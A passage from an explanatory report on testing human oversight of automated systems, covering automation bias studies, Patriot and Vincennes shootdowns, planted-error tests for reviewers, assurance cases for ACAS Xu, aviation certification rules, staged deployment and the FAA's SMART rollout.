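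Even 8.3 percent understates the problem, because participants whose first answer was wrong could not switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up about 11 percent of their right answers and civilians about 35 percent.

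The study cannot establish whether military training caused the difference. The civilians did barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to doubt themselves, and they took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. Only about half the rounds had correct advice, so this would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is implausible because their first answers were usually right. The figure seems to include everyone who kept their first answer, even if it already agreed with the advice, so the true rejection rate is unknown.

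Other experiments suggest that automation bias depends on who takes part and how much effort checking takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found the bias used online workers, who are paid to finish quickly and had no stake in the answer. Evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology. An assessor therefore has to test the actual operators on their own task rather than take an error rate from the literature.

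### Taking over when automation fails

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when automation gives no alert. In a simulated air traffic control task, 204 students had to keep aircraft apart during three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the software resolved conflicts by itself. For the others, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to intervene. In both groups, the software missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

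Students whose software normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed than students using a less automated version, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. A 12-second delay matters a great deal if the final warning comes 20 seconds before a collision, as it did over Washington, but much less if the aircraft are still minutes apart. The less automated version also had a drawback, since students using it intervened more often when there was no conflict.

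Workload had a larger effect on whether students caught the missed conflicts at all. The odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of about 1.75 for each point that a student's workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect. Students did better when they reported more trust than usual, although an earlier study by the same team had found that rising trust slowed people down. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for measuring performance.

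These participants were students, and their software failed on one conflict in five. Professional controllers are more skilled, but their equipment fails much less often, which gives them less reason to watch for failures. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Fatigue can also make people worse at judging whether they are right, even when their accuracy doesn't fall. In Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, 36 active-duty US military personnel searched sonar images for threats on the sea floor while staying awake for more than 24 hours. With software highlighting possible targets, their detection accuracy held steady, but their confidence became a less reliable guide to whether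 they were right. In real missions, commanders use such confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate. The participants never searched without the software while tired, so the study can't show how much the software helped them.

Long-term loss of skill is harder to establish. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley argues that operators lose proficiency as automation takes over their hands-on work, and that simulator sessions only partly make up for this loss because extreme situations are difficult to simulate. His argument is plausible, but he does not measure the loss. An assessor could measure it by testing operators without the system when they first qualify and every six months afterward.

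### Trust and training in Patriot crews

After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how crews had come to place "absolute trust" in automation. He described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed experts and watched crews train. They concluded that the crews had largely done what the Army taught them. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the culture around the system emphasised reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". Crews trained mostly on drills with a known correct sequence, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board of inquiry judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

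Patriot's developers knew that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft and assumed that operators would compensate, but Hawley reports that no test ever checked whether they could. Test planners treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the system's performance. They often dismissed problems as something that training could fix later, but most were never fixed.

The Defense Science Board recommended training with "unbriefed surprises", and the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But when Hawley returned to the subject in 2017, courses were not much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Rules had required "positive human control" of such weapons for about 20 years without clearly defining it. In Hawley's experience, the military considered the requirement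 met if someone was sitting at the controls.

Hawley's account is persuasive about how the Army prepared its crews, but he reconstructed events afterward and had warned of these problems in 1992. His account cannot show how often better-trained crews would have held fire. He also describes the opposite danger of crews trusting a system too little. During a mass missile attack, operators who check every engagement may be too slow to stop the missiles.

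### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system, showed it climbing.

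Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude and a civil transponder code. These pointed to an airliner but did not prove it, because a military aircraft can send a civil code. The crew had to interpret the data, and they fitted them to the attack they expected. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the answer under extreme stress, but this probably overstates what the software did.

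The Patriot crews in 2003 believed a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew had correct data and believed something else. Training people to be more sceptical of machines would help with the first error but could make the second worse. Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes in two decades of the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot, although the ship's system and Patriot had much in common.

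### Reviewing a thousand targets a day

In April 2026 retired General Michael Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command, said the command's targeting system could handle "over a thousand targets every 24 hours", Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A thousand targets a day is an average of one every 86 seconds.

A rate of 1,000 targets a day works out to one every 1.44 minutes. This doesn't measure the time spent reviewing each target, because many people share the work and can review fixed targets long before a war. The number of reviewers is more useful. With R reviewers on duty around the clock, each target gets 1.44 × R minutes of one person's attention. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, the command needs 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. An assessor can compare this number with the actual staffing.

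More reviewers won't help if they all use the same faulty source. Suppose 10 of the thousand targets are wrong and a reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors that the available evidence could reveal. If s is the share of errors that also appear in the database the reviewers consult, and c is the share of the others that they catch, the number of wrong targets left is

10 × [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)]

A second reviewer, working independently but from the same database, would catch 80 percent of what the first one missed:

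| Errors also in the reviewers' database | Left after one reviewer | Left after two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.4 |
| Half | 6 | 5.2 |
| All | 10 | 10 |

In the middle row, a second reviewer removes less than one additional error, while giving the first reviewer an independent source could remove four. At Minab, analysts had looked at the same building several times, but no one had corrected the database.

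Errors are also rare enough to make approval a habit. If 1 percent of targets are wrong, a reviewer who handles 50 a day will see no wrong targets on about three days out of five. A reviewer who approves every target will be right 99 percent of the time, so a high rate of correct decisions is no evidence that reviewers are checking.

### People also misidentify aircraft

Early on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many took to mean missiles fired from the ground. Sources later told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). An Iranian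 drone had recently killed six US soldiers in Kuwait, and Kuwaiti forces were tense when the jets appeared on radar.

A former pilot quoted in Hindustan Times' *Kuwait shoots down US jets* said that a pilot should first interrogate an unknown aircraft's transponder and, if there is no friendly reply, identify the aircraft by sight. It is unclear whether the F-15Es' identification friend or foe (IFF) systems were on. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that figures compiled for Congress listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses, which confirms that it was friendly fire but not who fired or why.

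If the newspaper's account is right, one person's mistaken belief led to three wrongful engagements. Replacing a classifier with a person therefore doesn't remove the risk, though one incident can't show which errs more often. The cause of a more recent loss is still uncertain. Investigators were considering whether friendly fire brought down a US F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter*.

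Software may also detect things that people miss, such as the vehicle in the 2019 raid in Syria or, perhaps, the changes at the Minab school, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Testers could measure this by giving people and software the same pairs of images, some with known changes, and counting how many each finds alone and how many they find together.

### A test with planted errors

The most direct way to test supervision is to plant known errors and see whether people stop them. Operators should know that such tests take place but not when. The tests should run in a simulator or an isolated copy of the system, because a false track planted in a battery that can fire could lead to a real launch.

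Two existing experiments show how to make the errors realistic. Smith and colleagues inserted artificial targets into real sonar recordings. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with professional air traffic controllers in which the software marked conflicts as managed when it had not solved them. This is a demanding test because the display gives controllers a false reason to stop looking. The study's performance score combined ratings with response times to a pop-up question, but an assessor would need to know how many false markings each controller caught.

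A good test goes like this:

1. Record the operator's own answer before showing the system's advice. This separates people who reject advice from those who already agreed with it, a distinction missing from the West Point figures.
2. Mix wrong advice with correct advice that the operator should follow. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* calls accepting wrong advice "misuse" and rejecting correct advice "disuse". Someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error but make the system useless.
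3. Plant some errors that other data would reveal and some that also appear in the operator's usual sources.
4. Vary the workload, the time of day and the hours already worked.
5. Measure the time from the error's appearance to an effective intervention. A correct objection after the missile has hit counts as a miss.

Invented results for a group of reviewers might look like this:

| Workload | Planted error | Wrong advice stopped in time | Correct advice followed |
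|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Visible in other data | 27 of 30 | 114 of 120 |
| Heavy | Visible in other data | 18 of 30 | 117 of 120 |
| Light | Also in the usual sources | 3 of 30 | 115 of 120 |

These reviewers made the right decision in 88 percent of all cases, but under heavy workload they let through 12 of 30 errors, so they need more staff or fewer targets. To catch the errors in the last row, they need another source of information, because none of their current evidence reveals those errors and training cannot change that.

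Testers can vary the system's reliability as well as the workload. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* reports an experiment in which 98 students had to identify ships through a simulated periscope. The automated advice was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Testers can use a design like this to find out whether operators learn when to trust a system, which an average over all conditions would hide.

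The number of planted errors limits what a test can prove. If reviewers catch 27 of 30, the 95 percent confidence interval for their catch rate runs from roughly 73 to 98 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that they catch at least 95 percent of errors requires 59 planted errors with no misses. Those errors need to be spread over many reviewers, because repeated trials with one person provide little information about the others.

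If errors are planted too often, operators will be more alert during the test than they would be in service, because people tend to stop searching early when what they are looking for is rare. At one planted error per 500 decisions, a test with 59 errors requires 29,500 decisions. A team that reviews a thousand decisions a day would need about a month, which is reasonable for a system that may be in use for decades. Shorter tests with more frequent errors are still useful for finding serious weaknesses, but the detection rates they produce are probably too high.

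Tests should check whether reviewers have the authority to stop errors they find. In some exercises, a senior officer should press the reviewer to approve a planted error because time is short. The assessor should also examine what happened when reviewers objected in real operations. If commanders routinely override objections, as they reportedly did with alerts about old data before the Minab strike, a reviewer's ability to spot errors won't prevent much harm.

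### Official assurances and the criticism of 2026

In spring 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible, not the software. The governing 2023 directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. The law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

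Critics doubt that human approval amounts to control, and witnesses made that argument to Congress in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns that these systems produce more information than people can process and that staff may approve a false assessment within seconds. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. It proposes a redesign in which governments agree in advance which judgements must remain human and use AI to improve checking as well as targeting.

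The Pentagon and its critics are partly answering different questions. The Pentagon's assurances concern who is responsible for a strike, and they can be true even if reviewers miss most errors. The critics question whether a reviewer could catch a mistake, but they have no measured detection rate to support their doubts. In the West Point experiment, cadets resisted most of the wrong advice, which is somewhat encouraging for the Pentagon. The critics still have reason for concern, because some cadets accepted wrong advice even when the picture in front of them showed the right answer, and an analyst looking at an old record of a building may have no such picture.

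## Getting approval and starting live use in stages

By this stage an assessor has audits, proofs, test results, monitor trials and detection rates for the people who supervise the system. An official must then decide whether this evidence justifies live use. The usual tool is an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions, with evidence for each claim.

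### An assurance case for a collision avoidance network

Suppose a manufacturer wants to install the experimental ACAS Xu networks on a fast uncrewed aircraft. Bak and Tran proved that a version with rounded inputs prevents all collisions when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The manufacturer's main claim is that at most one encounter in 100,000 at those speeds will end in a collision. The argument is that this follows if four supporting claims are true. Apart from the proof, the evidence here is invented:

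| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| With perfect sensors and exact turns, the aircraft never collides with an intruder that flies straight | Bak and Tran's proof, covering 3.7 million cases | The proof checks for a collision only once a second |
| The aircraft runs the version that the proof covers | The rounding step is in the aircraft's software, and its processor gave the right output for 10 million inputs | Other inputs might give a different output |
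| With sensor errors, delays and turning intruders, at most one encounter in 100,000 ends in a collision | 300,000 simulated encounters without a collision | The simulator may be wrong about sensors or intruders |
| The network never controls the aircraft below 1,000 feet per second | Tests of a monitor and fallback built to ASTM's standard | Switching in the middle of a turn could cause a collision |

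A reviewer can start from the last column. The doubt about speed is serious because a collision occurred with the original networks at 964 feet per second, so even a slight slowdown may put an aircraft in danger.

The main claim depends on all four supporting claims being true. If a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only about 81 percent sure of the main claim.

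The argument fails for a slow aircraft. Bak and Tran found a collision at 111 feet per second, which disproves any claim that collisions never happen, however many tests succeed. The manufacturer must correct the network or exclude that speed from the operating conditions.

The people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, which can make it worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An assessor should therefore have someone with no stake in the result look for reasons each claim might be false, and the written case should include answers to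 them.

### Why ordinary software approval fits learned systems poorly

Civil authorities normally accept aircraft software developed under DO-178C, an industry standard. Developers split a system's requirements into smaller ones until each is detailed enough to turn into code. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement must have a test. If a failure could be catastrophic, the tests must also cover both outcomes of every decision in the code and show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

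The 45 experimental ACAS Xu networks have about 13,300 learned parameters each, or roughly 600,000 in total. No requirement specifies the value of any individual parameter. Tracing them all to the requirement "give the right advisory" would not show that a network is safe, because a dangerous network's parameters could be traced to the same requirement.

Testing every decision in the code doesn't help much either. The program that runs a network is short, and its main decision is whether the sum at each ReLU is negative. The program makes this decision 300 times in one encounter and will almost certainly take both branches, so a single test could cover the decision completely, and the coverage would be the same for a good network and a bad one.

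DO-178C allows developers to check a data file separately from the code. This suits the ACAS X table better than a neural network, because a computer can check each table entry against the formula that should have produced it. There is no such formula for a single network parameter.

Better documentation alone would not solve the problem, because manufacturers often want to use machine learning for tasks that nobody can fully specify. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the example of perception in poor visibility. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, likewise told Asian and Pacific regulators that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements.

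The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE reached a similar conclusion in 2021. Warwick reports in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that they found existing standards inadequate for safety-critical AI. Much of DO-178C remains useful, however, because developers still need to verify the code that runs the network and control which version goes into each aircraft.

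### What civil authorities ask for

EASA has the most developed requirements. Its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, a type of requirement EASA uses when existing rules don't cover a new kind of design. It followed proposals to build neural networks into aircraft systems, and it requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in EASA's guidance on machine learning.

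The guidance sorts systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems decide or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no real-time human intervention. A tool that suggests routes to a traffic manager would probably be Level 1, and a drone that follows its own avoidance advisories would probably be Level 3.

Applicants must show how they chose and labelled their data, how the system handles abnormal conditions, and how they will detect worsening performance in service. They must also describe a realistic role for the operator, because EASA says placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA's suggested questions for applicants include what the system should not be used for, which is a good test of whether they have thought about its operating conditions.

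Binding rules are not yet final. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, and public comments closed in March 2026. As of September, the agency had not answered the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and it plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which includes systems that reason with explicit rules. Until the rules are final, a European manufacturer has to agree with EASA on much of the evidence for each project.

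The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan and doesn't set requirements. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterward. It proposes starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it.

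Both authorities expect to rely partly on a joint standard for developing machine-learning systems, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee writing it was formed in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE had listed a target of 31 December 2026. There was no public sign of a final edition by early December 2026, so an applicant who follows the draft may have to redo some work.

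NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) give a practical list of evidence in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*. Their list covers neural networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change afterward, such as the experimental ACAS Xu networks. They want evidence about the requirements, data and design, and about how the network fits into the aircraft. They also recommend that developers measure performance during development, after training ends, and after converting the network into the program that will run on the aircraft. The last measurement can reveal errors that the conversion introduced, such as those from less precise arithmetic.

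The list doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of danger. EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the risk but doesn't specify an amount either. An assessor therefore has to calculate the number of tests from the tolerable error rate.

### How weapons get approval

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets requirements for autonomous weapons beyond the software checks in *MIL-STD-882E*. The 2023 version requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get input from the operator. Developers must test the weapon again after a change, including one that results from machine learning.

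Senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon before development begins and again before it enters service. However, the directive exempts weapons that defend a staffed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they select only objects such as missiles as targets. Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify when it protects such a site, so the kind of system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 might not need senior review. The deputy secretary can also waive the review, but not the legal check, if there is an urgent military need.

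The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46. Congress created the office in 1983 to have someone outside the armed services' buying programmes judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon said that the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is likely in any large test system, but Patriot's history is a reason for concern. Operational tests had revealed its misclassifications before the war, and it was difficult to get anyone to fix them.

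The United Kingdom places more weight on a separate safety regulator. After the Nimrod review, it set up the Military Aviation Authority, which is part of the Ministry of Defence but independent of the commands that buy and fly aircraft. Its rules require a safety case for every military air system. In 2024 the ministry also published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that assigns responsibility for AI risks to named senior people.

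| System | Who checks, apart from the developer | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft equipment | EASA or the FAA, although the FAA delegates some checks to manufacturers' staff | The rules and guidance, but little of the applicant's evidence |
| US weapons | The operational test office, and senior officials where the directive requires it | The directive and summaries of some tests, but not the senior reviews |
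| UK military aircraft | The Military Aviation Authority | The rules and many accident inquiries, but rarely a safety case |

Civil regulators are more independent than military ones because they don't need the equipment. In all three cases, however, outsiders can read the rules but can rarely check whether a particular system met them. It is reasonable to keep a weapon's weak points secret, but harder to justify withholding the number of friendly tracks in a test and the number of wrong labels, since a military could publish both without describing the cases.

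### Silent running, advice and limited authority

Approval can start small. Suppose a learned tool recommends which aircraft to turn when two are on converging paths. It covers 20 sectors (blocks of airspace), each with 100 such conflicts a day. With invented limits, an approval plan might look like this:

| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent running:** the tool receives live data, but controllers don't see its output | Audits, proofs and simulations are complete, and developers have frozen the version | Live traffic is outside the operating conditions more than 1 percent of the time, or the tool gives a dangerous recommendation |
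| **Advice only:** controllers in one sector see recommendations during six quiet hours a day | Silent running has covered 30,000 conflicts without a dangerous recommendation, and trained controllers stop 90 percent of planted errors | A controller follows a dangerous recommendation, or controllers stop fewer than 80 percent of planted errors |
| **Limited authority:** the tool acts in that sector and those hours unless a controller cancels | The record without a dangerous recommendation has reached 300,000 conflicts, and the fallback has passed its tests | The tool causes aircraft to come too close, or needs the fallback more often than in tests |
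| **Expansion:** the tool moves to longer hours and one new sector at a time | Silent running in the new sector or hours meets the same limits | Any earlier stop condition occurs anywhere |

Silent running would cover 2,000 conflicts a day, or 30,000 in 15 days. If none of the recommendations is dangerous, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of dangerous recommendations is one in 10,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about four years, so the tool will have to go into use before silent running can show that the rate is that low.

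Restricting the next stage to quiet hours in one sector keeps the possible harm small. If one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous and controllers stop 90 percent of those, use in all 20 sectors would lead a controller to follow a dangerous recommendation about every 50 days. If the quiet hours in one sector produce 20 conflicts a day, this would happen about once every 5,000 days, or with a 1.2 percent chance during a 60-day trial. The other 19 sectors can continue silent running during the trial and add 114,000 conflicts to the evidence.

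Silent running can't show what would have happened if controllers had followed the tool, because they resolve each conflict their own way. Engineers have to simulate that outcome every time the controller and the tool disagree. Silent running also can't show whether controllers will accept bad advice or stop looking for conflicts themselves, which is why the next stage depends on planted errors.

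An air defence battery could run a classifier silently in peacetime with no connection to the launchers. The trial would include enough friendly and civil aircraft to measure how often the classifier wrongly labels them "hostile". With no real attacks, it would provide little evidence about missed missiles or performance under jamming.

Officials should write the stop conditions before the stage begins, when nobody is yet under pressure to explain away a failure. For less serious mistakes, stopping after the first one would be too strict. Suppose one needless recommendation in 1,000 is acceptable, and the rule is to stop after three in the first 1,000. A tool that just meets the limit has an 8 percent chance of being stopped, while one that makes the mistake five times as often has an 88 percent chance. Officials can adjust the rule until the risks of stopping an acceptable tool and of failing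 to stop a bad one are both acceptable.

### Retraining and incident reports

A retrained network is a new system, even if its code is identical. Agogino and colleagues describe the normal practice as using a fixed model for a period, then replacing it with another fixed model. The new version should go through silent running again alongside the one in service, and operators should be able to return to the old version quickly.

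Before approving a retrained version, the assessor should look at the cases it gets wrong that the old version got right, because retraining can introduce new errors even when the overall error rate falls. Suppose the old version makes 100 errors in 10,000 stored cases, and the new one makes 80. If 30 of those 80 are in cases that the old version got right, retraining has fixed 50 errors and introduced 30. Checking the new errors is especially important if they all involve one type of aircraft.

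Training the next version on data collected in service can also introduce errors. If a tool predicts that a sector will be too crowded and managers reroute flights around it, the records will show that the sector never became crowded. A model trained on those records without the rerouting decisions could learn to classify the original traffic pattern as harmless. Developers should therefore record every recommendation and what people did about it.

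Each incident report should include the software version, the inputs, the recommendation, the operator's response and the outcome. Staff should also report errors that someone caught in time, because these are far more common than accidents and reveal the same faults. Employees need protection when they report a problem. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US pilots and controllers since 1976, and was given the job partly because it has no power to punish them. A fall in reports may mean that a system has improved, or that people have become afraid to report problems.

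### The launch of SMART

The FAA is introducing its newest traffic management tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), in stages. SMART combines about 200 streams of data on weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing. It predicts congestion hours, days or weeks ahead and recommends changes to schedules and routes. Air Space Intelligence, which had made software for airline dispatchers, is building it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million that also covers a replacement for the FAA's traffic flow system.

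According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington analyse the AI output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The centre passes them to air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

The FAA promised a cautious start, which one of its advisers described in June 2026 as a "bounded introduction" for traffic at 24,000 feet and above (CAPA, *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment*, 2026). On 21 September the agency began limited use of the software in the airspace around the three main Washington airports. It is unclear whether the altitude limit still applied.

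MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes the FAA as saying that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

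A planning tool can still affect safety, because it may underestimate the traffic in a sector and send more aircraft there than the controller can handle. Three layers of review should catch obvious mistakes, but they offer less protection if every reviewer sees the same wrong forecast. Local managers probably add the most protection, because they know their own staff and airspace.

### Objections from Congress, controllers and airlines

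Congressman Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called for SMART's suspension on the day it launched. In *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), he said he had learned that controllers had no say in the design and no training before the launch. He wanted the tool switched off at least until controllers' feedback and independent stress tests established "beyond doubt" that it was safe. No test can prove any system safe beyond doubt, but his request for independent tests was reasonable. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford later eased some of Beyer's worries. Beyer still signed a letter on 9 October asking for a pause.

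The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not judge the tool's effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Although SMART's direct users are traffic managers, controllers have to handle the traffic that results and are likely to notice problems that planners miss.

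Airlines' views are harder to establish. Beyer cited a press report that they were privately "panicking" about the tool's hasty introduction. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* reports that in public, the heads of United, Delta, American and Southwest were supportive or described their work with the FAA. Both accounts could be true, since an airline can want fewer delays and still worry about software that changes its schedules at short notice.

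Other lawmakers questioned the choice of Washington, one of the country's most complex airspaces, for the first stage. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* describes a request for the Government Accountability Office to examine that decision and the FAA's risk assessments and performance standards. Some also feared that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. Hallucination is more of a concern for chatbots than for forecasting tools, but a wrong forecast can also do harm.

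### Expansion on day 50 of 90

On 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which manage traffic between airports. According to FAA figures that Ryan reports, 180 flights had taken new routes with the tool's help, saving an average of about 10 minutes and 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

The 180 changes over fifty days amount to fewer than four flights a day. The figures suggest that SMART can be useful, but they don't include how many recommendations staff rejected, how many forecasts were wrong or whether other flights lost time. Even if all 180 changes were harmless, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of harmful ones would be 1.7 percent. The figures also provide no evidence about how SMART would perform in a January snowstorm in Chicago, because they cover only autumn days around Washington.

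FAA chief Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded it because aviation companies wanted to test it on other routes. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Congressman Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the project had a safety officer and that SMART was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmarks. Demand from companies is a reason to run a wider trial, but it doesn't show that the tool is ready for one.

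Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped flights nationwide for nearly five hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*. That separation is the best argument for the FAA's approach, because it means a SMART failure should mostly cause delays and managers can go back to planning without the tool.

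Nobody outside the FAA can tell what would make it stop the deployment. The agency both runs air traffic control and oversees its safety, so published criteria for stopping matter more here than for equipment that a manufacturer submits to a separate regulator. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that 24 House Democrats asked in November for the validation data and the plans for outages. They also cited reports of possible retaliation against employees who had raised safety concerns. The FAA said it would reply to them directly. If employees did face retaliation, the agency may have lost its best source of early warnings.

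### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird, a research project that began in 2021, is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the main UK air traffic control company. The team built a simulation of UK airspace from recorded flights and trained agents in it to do the controllers' job of deciding which instructions to give aircraft. The team originally aimed to move on to live trials.

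The researchers also tested agents on simulator exercises from the course for trainee controllers, and professional instructors judged the results. Their judgment is better than a score the developers invent, because instructors notice problems that a count of conflicts misses, such as a legal but awkward instruction that creates work for the next sector.

However, passing a human exam is weaker evidence for an agent than for a person. Examiners can assume that a trainee who handles 50 exercises well will also behave sensibly in situations that aren't on the exam. A learned agent may not, and even 50 successes out of 50 would only show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 6 percent. Testers can partly make up for this by running each exercise thousands of times with different winds, delays and pilot errors, which would be impossible with a trainee.

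Before working alone, trainee controllers who pass handle live traffic beside an instructor who can take over at any moment. They then qualify only for particular sectors. A controller who moves to an unfamiliar sector has to train and qualify again, and a learned agent should have to do the same.
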